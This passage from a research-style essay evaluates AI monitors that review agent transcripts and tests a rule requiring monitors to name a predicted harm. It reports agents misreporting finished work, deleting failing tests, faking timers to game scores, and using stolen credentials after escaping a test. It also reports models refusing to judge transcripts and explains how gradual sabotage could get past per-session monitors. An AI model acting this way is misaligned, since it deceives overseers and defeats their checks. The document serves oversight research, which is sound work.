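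A developer could make such a promise precise by choosing a limit in advance. If the weekly test has 1,000 requests, chance would seldom move a 98% refusal rate by more than a point or two. A rule to investigate any three-point fall would therefore cause few false alarms from chance, and would have sent the engineer's results to a reviewer before they reached 91%.

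## AI monitors that review the work of AI agents

The laws in California and the EU mostly govern what people must report to the authorities. Inside an AI company, another AI system is often the first to read an agent's transcript, and developers pass suspicious sessions through several stages of AI review before a person reviews them.

Researchers could test a named-harm rule fairly easily on AI monitors by giving the same monitor the same transcript with and without the rule. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from studies of how often these monitors raise false alarms, whether they can identify the harm in a session, and whether their explanations are true.

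### False alarms on METR's transcripts

In October 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. Some show reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score without doing the task properly. Others show sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it could. METR tested its monitors only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had checked by hand.

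Each monitor was a language model instructed to score a transcript from 0 to 10 and give a reason. METR evaluated the scores by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

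METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case, because that would produce too many false alarms. They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, which refused to judge the transcripts.

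A 5% false alarm rate is high for everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. A monitor that caught 87% of those cases and had a 5% false alarm rate would find about 150 of the 172 and raise about 420 false alarms, so nearly three in four flags would be wrong. This estimate is rough because overselling a result is not quite the same as cheating on a test.

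Real sandbagging may also be harder to catch than these figures suggest. METR found no severe examples in its existing transcripts, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and then had another model edit out any mention of the instruction. Many of the resulting examples are obvious, whereas an agent that was good at sandbagging might just look like a weaker model.

False alarm rates can differ widely between monitors given the same instructions. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six inexpensive language models up to 5,021 transcripts from six collections, including MALT, and asked them to rate how likely each transcript was to show reward hacking. With the threshold for a flag set at 50 out of 100, the false alarm rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Four of the stronger monitors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT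 and another collection of long sessions with tools than on the rest. A company's monitors mostly have to read sessions of this kind.

### Cheating and honest failure

Agents make honest mistakes far more often than they cheat, and either can produce a higher score than the work deserves. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) tested whether monitors can tell the two apart. An agent had to check four orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by deleting unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them.

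Suppose one agent is given four orders to check, checks two correctly and deletes the other two. A second agent checks all four but gets two quantities wrong. Both score 100% despite doing half the work. To label such sessions, Kezendirane replayed them and undid any cheating at the end. Restoring the deleted orders lowers the first agent's score to 50%, while the second agent's session contains no cheating to undo.

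The monitors read 60 sessions, which included 14 attempts to cheat and 35 honest failures. Kezendirane varied two things:

- **Evidence.** One view contained the task, the agent's report and a full log of its actions. The other added a computed list of what each action had changed.
- **Instructions.** One version listed the two ways to cheat and told the monitor that nothing else counted. The other defined cheating by its effect, as any action that raises the score without real progress.

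The second version of the instructions is closer to a named-harm rule, because the monitor has to consider what an action leads to. These are the main results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a more capable one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Monitor | Instructions | Evidence | Cheating caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | List of cheats | Log | 10 | 10 |
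| Llama | List of cheats | Log and changes | 13 | 20 |
| Llama | Effect on score | Log and changes | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini | List of cheats | Log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini | List of cheats | Log and changes | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini | Effect on score | Log | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini | Effect on score | Log and changes | 9 | 1 |

For Llama, changing the instructions reduced false alarms or misses only by increasing the other. Gemini raised few false alarms under any instructions, and asking it about effects helped slightly, if at all. There were only 14 cases of cheating, so a difference of one or two could be chance. The list of changes didn't clearly help either, since it doubled Llama's false alarms and lowered Gemini's recall. A simple program that checked for the two known cheats caught all 14 cases with one false alarm, so a developer who can describe a cheat exactly may not need a language model to find it.

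Kezendirane then tested a cheat that neither set of instructions mentioned. The agent added orders from outside the task to its list and completed them properly, which raised the share of orders completed. Gemini flagged none of 25 such sessions. When it had the log and the instructions about effects, all 25 of its explanations mentioned the added orders, but it did not treat them as a way of raising the score.

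This is a problem for a named-harm rule because the monitor had found the important fact but not its consequence, so it had no harm to name. A monitor instructed to report any work outside the task would probably have sent all 25 sessions to a reviewer.

Llama did better. With the log and the list of cheats, it flagged all 25 sessions and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But its explanations were all false, because each described the agent removing required orders from the list when it had added some. A reviewer who rejected every flag with a false explanation would have rejected 25 correct flags.

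### Identifying the right harm

Monitors are much better at detecting that a session is unsafe than at identifying the harm it caused. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 simulated agent transcripts, about half of them unsafe. The models classified each session as safe or unsafe and, for the unsafe ones, chose the main harm from ten categories, such as loss of privacy, financial loss or physical injury. GPT-5.4 flagged 87.1% of the unsafe sessions and about 40% of the safe ones. It chose the right harm for only 30.2% of the unsafe sessions.

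If a developer discarded every escalation that named the wrong harm, GPT-5.4's recall would fall from 87% to at most 30%. A real rule would probably be less strict, because reviewers seldom know the right answer in advance. But a rule that accepts any plausible harm may exclude almost no escalations.

Part of the gap comes from the test itself, which counted only one answer as correct even though a single session can cause several harms. When five people audited the transcripts' labels, they changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict five times but made 165 corrections to the finer labels, which cover the cause, the type of failure and the harm. People may therefore also find it harder to agree on the harm than on whether something went wrong.

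Training can narrow the gap. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a small model trained to diagnose unsafe sessions. The model chose the right harm from a fixed list 62.9% of the time, but it did so after the session had ended. The named-harm rule would often require a monitor to predict a harm that has not happened yet, with no list to choose from.

Results are mixed for systems that do make predictions. *SafePred* (2026) tested a guard that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action and steers the agent away from danger. This guard recognised long-term risks better than guards that reacted only to the current action. But *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving such predictions a larger role did not steadily improve safety. Both studies concern guards that intervene directly. A poor prediction may do less damage when a person reviews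 it first.

A monitor told exactly what to look for can still raise false alarms. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had AI scanners search transcripts for four specific flaws in the tests that agents take, such as broken tools. Human graders checked a sample. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the cases in which an agent could pass by guessing. It caught 74% of the tool failures, but only about one in six of its flags for them was right. Some false alarms occurred because the scanners lacked context. In one test, they reported missing software as a fault, but the designers had left it out on purpose so that the agent would have to install it.

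### A form for escalating a concern

A developer could turn the named-harm rule into a form that the monitor fills in. In one of the sessions that Zhang describes, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests that check whether parts of a program work together. The agent deleted a failing test that it had not managed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A monitor might fill in the form like this (the harm, dates and probability are invented):

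| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted the tests |
| Predicted harm | A fault in the feature for resuming saved work will reach customers |
| Party affected | Customers who resume work they started earlier |
| Time window | Within 30 days of the next release |
| Next observable sign | The deleted test still fails when someone restores it and runs it |
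| Probability | 40% |

The next observable sign is the most useful field for a reviewer, who can restore the test and run it in a few minutes, long before any customer encounters the fault. If the test passes, the reviewer can lower the estimated probability of harm, though the agent's report was still misleading.

A second reviewer, which could be another language model, would check the form before a person saw it. Ordinary software could first confirm that the quoted lines are in the transcript. The reviewer would then read the surrounding session, look for the predicted sign, and consider innocent explanations, as American banks must before they report a customer.

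A second reviewer can make a judgement worse. In August 2026 METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI to analyse them. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one AI analyst did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. It reports that a second analyst then suggested the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting.

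A second reviewer therefore needs instructions to verify the agent's own account. It should also read the original transcript, not just the first monitor's quotations. Quan and colleagues had one model pick the most suspicious passages in a session, then had the same model or another judge the session from those passages alone. When the stronger Qwen 3.5 Flash did both jobs, its AUC fell slightly, from 0.977 to 0.958. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano picked the passages and Qwen judged the session, the AUC fell to 0.879.

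In all 25 sessions, Llama cited the right action but misdescribed it. A reviewer who looked up that action and judged it independently could have found the cheat. This suggests that reviewers should not reject a flag only because the monitor's explanation is wrong.

The strictest version of the form would require a monitor to name a predicted harm. A looser version would accept "unknown" but put those forms at the back of the queue.

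### Why naming a harm may filter very little

The main technical objection to the rule is that a language model can describe a plausible harm for almost any transcript. If a monitor produces 1,100 flags, of which 100 are true, it could also name a plausible harm for nearly all of the 1,000 false ones.

| Stage | True flags left | False flags left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
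| After the monitor must name a harm | 95 | 900 | 10% |
| After a reviewer checks the claims | 80 | 100 | 44% |

Requiring the monitor to name a harm removes few false alarms by itself, because the monitor can name one for nearly every harmless session too. A developer who adopted the rule without checking the named harms would gain almost nothing. Checking them removes most of the false alarms, but in the example it also removes 15 more true flags. Naming the harm is still useful if it gives the reviewer something definite to check.

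There is good evidence that AI monitors' explanations can be false. Llama's 25 explanations described something that had not happened. A monitor can also be wrong when it reports no problem, as in one of METR's transcripts. An agent that had to make a program run faster altered the clock so that the scoring software would record a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the session a score of 0, explaining that the agent had made the program faster "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment". The code that altered the clock was in the transcript, with a comment explaining what it did.

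Training can also teach an AI system to invent concerns. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor model to question other models and look for bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for its results on models with a hidden behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

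Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the training used models with nothing to find. They concluded that the harmless models were necessary to keep false alarms low. A monitor that has to name harms probably needs harmless transcripts in its training too, because if it sees only dangerous ones, it never learns when to answer that there is no harm.

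Inventing a harm might matter less if the monitor still gave the session a low probability. Reviewers could then ignore the described harm and use the probability, but only if the probability is reliable.

### Scoring dated predictions

Supporters of the rule can reply that developers can check dated predictions and record how often they are wrong. A monitor that invents harms would soon have a bad record, even if its predictions sounded convincing.

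A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the predictions. Here *p* is the probability the monitor gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three monitors each make the same ten predictions, and two of the ten come true.

| Monitor | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for all ten | 0.65 |
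| B | 20% for all ten | 0.16 |
| C | 70% for the two that come true and one other, 5% for the remaining seven | 0.07 |

For monitor A, each prediction that comes true adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the other eight adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6.5, and dividing by ten gives 0.65. Monitor B has the right average, but it doesn't help a reviewer choose which case to read first. Monitor C has the best score because it mostly separates the real dangers from the rest.

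When harms are rare, a developer should also compare each monitor's Brier score with that of a monitor that always gives the base rate. If one prediction in 1,000 comes true, a monitor that always answers 0% scores 0.001, which looks excellent although the monitor is useless. A monitor that always gives the base rate scores about the same.

Existing monitors do not estimate probabilities especially well. METR found that its monitors rarely gave scores between the extremes of 0 and 10. Quan and colleagues trained a small model to detect reward hacking, and its average AUC on unfamiliar collections rose from 0.859 to 0.895. But its Brier score worsened from 0.180 to 0.190, because it became more confident in some of its mistakes. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Rewarding the model directly for a good Brier score produced an improvement small enough to be chance. All these scores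 concern whether an agent had already cheated, and predicting a future harm is likely to be harder.

Scoring also creates problems. If a reviewer stops the agent, the harm never happens and a good prediction looks like a false alarm. The next observable sign named on the form partly solves this, because the reviewer can look for it before intervening. The record covers only the sessions the monitor flagged, so it leaves out whatever the monitor missed. A monitor could also improve its record by predicting near-certain events, such as the agent editing another file, unless someone else decides which events count as harm.

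Predictions of slow harms are the hardest to score. If a monitor predicts that an agent's shortcuts will make a program impossible to maintain within 18 months, the developer must wait that long to score the prediction. A developer who retrains the monitor every few months would train it mainly on quick harms, so it could get steadily better at predicting those while learning nothing about slow ones.

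### An experiment to test the rule

Researchers could test the rule directly by giving one monitor the same transcripts with three different sets of instructions:

- Give a suspicion score from 0 to 100.
- Give the score and quote the evidence for it.
- Give the score and name the harm you expect, or answer that you can't name one.

The transcripts might include 10,000 harmless ones and 100 for each of four kinds of danger. These could be data leaks, cheating on tests, slow sabotage and some misbehaviour that no instruction mentions, like the extra orders in Kezendirane's study. The harmless transcripts should include many honest failures.

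Reviewers should spend the same amount of time, perhaps 100 hours, reading transcripts from each of the three versions, starting with the highest-scoring. Comparing the versions at a fixed score, such as 50, would be misleading because one set of instructions might raise every score. Time is a fairer limit than the number of flags because a named harm could make a flag quicker to check, or slower if it sends the reviewer looking for something that isn't there.

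Researchers should then compare recall for each kind of danger. These invented results show why the total is not enough:

| Dangerous sessions found in 100 hours | Score only | Quote evidence | Name a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks (of 100) | 70 | 80 | 95 |
| Cheating on tests (of 100) | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Slow sabotage (of 100) | 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Unfamiliar misbehaviour (of 100) | 40 | 35 | 20 |
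| Total (of 400) | 230 | 235 | 240 |

The rule that monitors must name a harm has the best total here, but it finds only half as many unfamiliar dangers as the plain score. A developer who saw only the last row would adopt the rule without knowing about this weakness.

The third version needs two analyses, one that keeps every score and one that discards sessions for which the monitor could not name a harm. Thinking about consequences might improve the monitor's scores even if discarding the flags it could not explain makes the results worse. In that case, a developer could ask the monitor to name a harm without making that a condition of escalation.

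A hundred examples of each kind should be enough to detect large differences. Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 100 confirmed cases are enough to estimate recall to within roughly eight percentage points. Researchers could then detect a fall from 40% to 20%, but probably not one from 40% to 35%. Natural examples would be hard to find. If one transcript in ten contained the problem, people would have to read about 1,000 to find 100 cases, and serious sabotage is far rarer. Researchers would therefore have to plant most of the dangerous sessions, which risks making them too obvious.

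Transcripts labelled harmless need checking too. METR estimates that about 6% of the transcripts it presumed harmless without a full review are mislabelled. At that rate, 10,000 supposedly harmless transcripts would contain about 600 cases of misbehaviour, more than the 400 dangerous sessions in the experiment, and some flags counted as false alarms would be correct. Graders should read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the others, without seeing the monitor's explanation or knowing which instructions it had. Mohl and colleagues let their graders see the scanners' output in the final test, which could have influenced the grades.

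The experiment would also need to test several monitors, since Llama and Gemini responded so differently to the same change of instructions. A rule that helps one model could increase another's misses, so a developer would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the monitor.

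## Gradual sabotage and other harms without a single event

The monitors that METR and others tested mostly judge one transcript at a time. This works when an agent deletes a test or misuses a password, because the act is in the transcript, but it works badly when the harm comes from hundreds of sessions that each look normal.

An agent commits gradual sabotage by deliberately doing many pieces of work slightly worse than it could, so that each fault looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose an AI company uses an agent to help test new safety methods. Over six months the agent runs 1,000 small experiments, and in 20 or 30 of them it chooses a poor comparison or ignores an odd result, as human researchers sometimes do by accident. The company could end up trusting a safety method that doesn't work, and nobody could trace the mistake to a single experiment.

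Gradual sabotage differs from honest poor work only in the agent's intention, which a monitor can rarely see. An agent that had become careless after an update might leave very similar transcripts. The company would want to know about both problems, although it would respond to them differently.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model, meaning one that acts in ways a reasonable person would clearly object to, might contribute to a catastrophe. Most of them involve an act that a monitor could name, such as the model copying itself to an outside computer or planting a weakness in code for a later model to exploit. The first pathway, "diffuse sandbagging" on research that matters for safety, is close to gradual sabotage and involves no such act.

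Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging is "likely to be mitigated". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company rates the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, still rates the risk as low.

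Anthropic attributed the increase, which had little to do with sandbagging, to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. People could find and describe those incidents. If a company revises its rating mainly after incidents, the rating may not change when a danger produces none.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, examined Anthropic's reasoning claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He says the argument about most other threats is essentially that a model would have to think about its plan so much that monitors would catch it at least once. That argument is weaker for gradual sabotage, because catching one poor experiment proves very little. On Anthropic's separate claim about diffuse sandbagging, Mowshowitz agrees that monitors would probably catch a model doing it consciously, at least over time. He is less confident about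 work that suffers because a model lacks motivation, which he thinks already happens to some extent. He doubts that the effects are a serious problem yet, but he calls Anthropic's argument overconfident.

Anthropic also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If so, a model planning gradual sabotage might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, and a monitor could then easily name the harm. But Anthropic acknowledges that the models may be better at concealment than it believes.

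Outsiders have not checked this very deeply. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents sometimes secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. A monitor could find each of these acts in a single session. The simulations don't show that a model could or would keep up a long series of small, plausible errors.

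### Why the rule produces no alarm

Suppose a monitor has read a month of an agent's work and estimates a 30% chance that something is wrong. It identifies ten possible harms, only one of which would be occurring, and has no evidence favouring any of them, so it assigns each 3%. If the named-harm rule allows escalation only when a single harm reaches 10%, the monitor cannot escalate.

The outcome depends on how finely the monitor divides its suspicion:

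| How the monitor describes the problem | Chance of each harm | Result with a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One broad harm: the agent's work is getting worse | 30% | Escalate |
| Three harms: to customers, to security or to research | 10% | Escalate |
| Ten specific harms | 3% | No escalation |

The evidence is the same in every row, but a monitor that thinks carefully about what might happen is the least able to raise an alarm because it produces the longest list of possible outcomes.

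Suppose that rereading a sample of the agent's work costs $5,000 and would reveal any of the ten harms, preventing a $100,000 loss. The expected benefit is 30% of $100,000, or $30,000, so the company should pay for the check. If each harm needed its own $5,000 investigation, each investigation would have an expected benefit of only $3,000, and none would be worth the money. The rule is therefore reasonable when each harm needs a separate investigation, but it blocks useful warnings when one check would cover them all.

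Analysts had a similar difficulty before the Cuban missile crisis, when they were uneasy about Soviet plans but could not have named the missiles. Gradual sabotage is also hard to detect because each session contains hardly any evidence. Suppose 2% of an honest agent's code changes are faulty, compared with 3% of a saboteur's. The saboteur's changes are only 1.5 times as likely to be faulty. If the monitor initially puts the probability of sabotage at 0.1%, one faulty change raises it to about 0.15%.

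No sensible rule would have a monitor escalate on that evidence. But if the company also discards it, nobody can combine it with evidence of the next fault, as investigators do with bank reports that are each weak on their own.

### Searching many transcripts together

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system that looks for groups of transcripts that are harmful in combination. In the paper's main example, one request is for a script that encrypts files, and another is for a web page demanding payment to unlock them. Neither request establishes misuse on its own, but together they make up most of a ransomware attack.

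Meerkat works in four steps:

1. Software converts each transcript into numbers that represent its content, then groups similar transcripts into clusters.
2. An AI agent receives the clusters and a safety requirement in plain language, such as "Model answers cannot be combined to do harm".
3. The agent inspects the clusters, compares transcripts and returns to the suspicious ones for a closer look.
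4. It gives a verdict on the whole collection, lists the groups that seem to break the requirement and scores each transcript for how likely it is to belong to one.

The team compared this with an ordinary monitor that scores each transcript separately. For the hardest tests, they split an attack into six requests and hid them in a set of about 600 transcripts. They measured average precision, which is higher when harmful transcripts rank nearer the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.02.

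Meerkat, using the Qwen3.5 model, scored 0.142 on attacks involving biology, while the ordinary monitor scored close to 0. That is a large improvement, but a reviewer working down Meerkat's list would still read roughly six harmless transcripts for each harmful one. Meerkat also did better than two systems designed to combine evidence across transcripts.

The search's results varied between runs. Stein and colleagues ran it ten times on one difficult hacking case at each of several levels of reasoning effort. Only one of the ten runs at the lowest level ranked the transcripts better than chance, compared with five of ten at the highest level, which used 13 times as much reasoning. A company would therefore need to run such a search several times, because a single run that found nothing would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

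Meerkat's advantage over an ordinary monitor was smaller for reward hacking, because one transcript often contains enough evidence of cheating. An AI agent that had to search the collection without Meerkat's clusters often failed.

Meerkat also found problems in real test results. The team examined 364 transcripts from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a well-known test of agents. They found that software from the entry's developers had given the agent files with extra information, including the exact answers to two tasks. When they replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped to 14th place. On CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, they found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, about four times the rate in earlier audits.

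These searches began with a written requirement, but it could be far broader than a predicted harm. Once Meerkat has put the pieces of a ransomware attack together, the harm is easy to name. A named-harm rule would therefore discard very little if applied after the search, but it would discard most of the pieces if applied to each transcript beforehand.

Gradual sabotage doesn't form a recognisable plot even when its parts are viewed together. A reviewer who compared 1,000 slightly weak experiments would see only that the agent makes more mistakes than it used to.

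### Summaries and counts

Anthropic's hierarchical summaries, built to reveal patterns such as click farms, also combine evidence from many sessions. The company now uses a hierarchical summarisation tool to monitor agents in its own offices too. According to Mowshowitz, AI monitors read the agents' work, and a second stage filters out common false alarms and passes the most worrying actions to researchers, who review about 50 transcripts a week by hand.

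Summaries work well for detecting the click farm because every session involves the same odd clicking, which even a short summary will include. They are probably less good at revealing gradual sabotage. A one-line summary of a slightly weak experiment may look the same as the summary of a good one, so evidence of the weakness can be lost before anyone looks for a pattern.

Counting faults avoids this problem because each one stays in the record. A study of 8,600 real coding sessions used a language model to judge each session against written criteria. A second model then made the best case for the agent's innocence before confirming any serious violation. Agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in roughly 2% of sessions, and seriously oversold their work about as often.

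The judge could treat misleading claims as overselling even if the agent didn't mean to deceive anyone, but it had instructions not to call a case serious when the agent seemed to believe a mistaken claim. That rule is fair when judging one session. Gradual sabotage can look like honest mistakes, though, and the rule would leave those cases out of the serious count, so a company tracking slow decline should count the less serious cases as well.

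A single measurement can't show whether 2% is normal for these agents. If the share were 2% in March and 3% in September, the change would be more informative than either figure.

### A running total of small faults

Factories have long used the cumulative-sum test to detect small changes like this. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 to show when a production process had begun to make more defective goods. An AI developer could use the same test on an agent's code changes.

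The test compares two possibilities, here that 2% of changes are faulty, as usual, or that the share has risen to 3%. Each change adds a small amount of evidence to a running total:

- A faulty change adds ln(0.03 / 0.02), or about 0.405.
- A sound change adds ln(0.97 / 0.98), which is about −0.010.

The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good work can't hide a later decline. In symbols, the total after change *n* is

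*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ),

where *x*ₙ is the amount that the change adds. The developer might raise an alarm when the total reaches 4.6, which is the natural logarithm of 100. At that point, the results since the total last stood at zero are about 100 times as likely if the share is 3% as if it is 2%.

While the true share is 2%, the total tends to fall. If the share rises to 3%, each change adds an average of 0.03 × 0.405 − 0.97 × 0.010, or about 0.0022. Dividing 4.6 by that average gives about 2,000 changes. Larger increases show up much faster:

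| True share of faulty changes | Average added per change | Changes needed to add 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.0019 | Reaches 4.6 only by chance |
| 3% | +0.0022 | About 2,000 |
| 5% | +0.0105 | About 440 |
| 10% | +0.0313 | About 150 |

(Keeping the total from going below zero makes the test slightly faster, so a rise to 3% would take about 1,650 changes on average.)

If 3% of 2,000 changes are faulty, there are about 60 faulty changes instead of the usual 40. None of the 20 extra faults has to look suspicious. False alarms would also be rare, since a component with a steady 2% fault rate would set off the alarm roughly once every 50,000 changes. A company that made 100,000 changes a month across all its components could expect about two false alarms in that time, which a small team could investigate.

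An alarm from this test shows a departure from normal, but not who will suffer or even whether anything harmful is happening. The engineer who saw a model's refusal rate fall from 98% to 91% had similar evidence, and a strict named-harm rule would block both warnings.

One weakness of the test is that the normal share of faults, the first number a developer has to supply, keeps changing as agents, tools and tasks change. If the developer recalculates it every month from the latest results, a slow decline will become the new normal, but without any recalculation the test will keep raising alarms about changes that everyone already understands. One solution is to give each new agent the same set of old tasks and compare its results with those of earlier agents.

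Most increases will also have innocent causes. The agent may be working on harder problems, or a deadline may have led people to approve work too quickly. Better testing could raise the recorded share from 2% to 3% just by finding faults that people used to miss. A more worrying problem is that the test counts only the faults someone has found, so it will miss a decline in quality that reviewers and automated checks also miss.

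Waiting for 2,000 code changes could also cause a long delay. A company that makes 500 changes a day would reach that threshold in four days, but a small team that makes 50 a week would need 40 weeks. By then, customers might have been using some of the faulty code for months. A lower threshold would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

### Slow harm to a whole society

Some researchers worry about similar slow harms to entire societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

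The argument starts from the fact that institutions depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. The economy, politics and culture could also affect one another. For instance, companies that profit from automation might lobby for laws that favour it, while AI-made media make automation seem normal. Each decision to automate could be sensible for whoever makes it, yet together these decisions could leave people with almost no influence and no way to regain it.

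A common objection is that AI systems which do what people want would help them notice gradual harm and stop it. Voters could ask an AI adviser whether a new law would weaken them, and shareholders could tell a company's AI managers to protect human interests. Rich countries also support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a less convincing reason to ignore the possibility, because people can see a problem coming and still fail to prevent it. A country that limited automation might fall behind its rivals, and a company that did so might go bankrupt. Pensioners may also be a poor guide to a world in which hardly anyone works, because they can vote and most of them once worked or have relatives who do.

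In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society. For example, manipulation might erode trust while cyberattacks damage infrastructure and job losses strain the economy. Eventually, a shock that the society would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

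The main problem with this argument is that societies repair themselves through courts, elections and new laws, so harms that arrive slowly may never accumulate. The theory also doesn't specify how much damage would make collapse likely, which makes it hard to disprove and hard to turn into an alarm. Kasirzadeh's supporters can reply that the harms make one another worse, since people who no longer trust the news are less likely to agree on a repair. To judge between the two views, researchers would have to measure how quickly societies recover as well as how much harm they suffer.

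A named-harm rule wouldn't entirely exclude either argument, because both researchers and critics can name the final harm. But they can't say when it would happen or which person would be responsible, and the signs are ambiguous. A fall in workers' share of national income would fit Kulveit and colleagues' account, but it has many other possible causes. An AI company's monitor couldn't find this kind of harm by reading transcripts, since a session in which an agent does someone's accounts looks the same whether or not society is in danger. Economists and statistical agencies are better placed to watch for it.

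### Falling quality as a concrete harm

Supporters of the rule can answer much of this criticism by defining harm more broadly. "Quality is falling in this component" names a specific component and a trend that a reviewer can check. The monitor could also predict that about 60 of the next 2,000 changes will be faulty, compared with the usual 40. That prediction is concrete enough to test and score, even though the monitor cannot determine why quality is falling or whether the agent intends harm.

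With this definition, the monitor in the earlier example could assign its whole 30% to one broad harm and pass the threshold. The rule would still exclude a bare statement that something about the agent seems wrong. A developer could decide how much detail to require by asking whether a reviewer would know what to check first.

A good reason to keep some such limit is that suspicion of gradual sabotage is almost impossible to disprove. An agent's mistakes may be part of the plan, and its good work may be an attempt to gain trust. A monitor could reasonably give every agent a small chance of being a saboteur and never see evidence that reduces that chance to zero. If the monitor has to predict a measurable decline, the agent can be cleared when that decline doesn't happen.

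Reviewers' time is limited too. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions a week and flags 1% of them as odd for reasons it can't explain. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week could review only 5% of those 1,000 flags, even if it reviewed nothing else.

The broader definition still has an important gap, because a monitor can only report a decline in something the developer measures. An agent might write code with no more faults than before but give worse advice about which experiments to run, and bad advice is much harder to count than faults. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's monitors should also report anything they don't understand, even if it turns out not to be misalignment, which is nearly the opposite of requiring them to name a harm.

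A developer could do a little of both by reserving five of the 50 weekly reviews for randomly selected unexplained flags. Each of the 1,000 flags would have only a 0.5% chance of being read, which is too low to help against a rare danger. But a diffuse harm may cause many of the flags. If it caused 200 of them, the five reviews would include at least one of those about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The first such transcript would probably look like an ordinary mistake, so reviewers would need to keep notes and compare them over several weeks.
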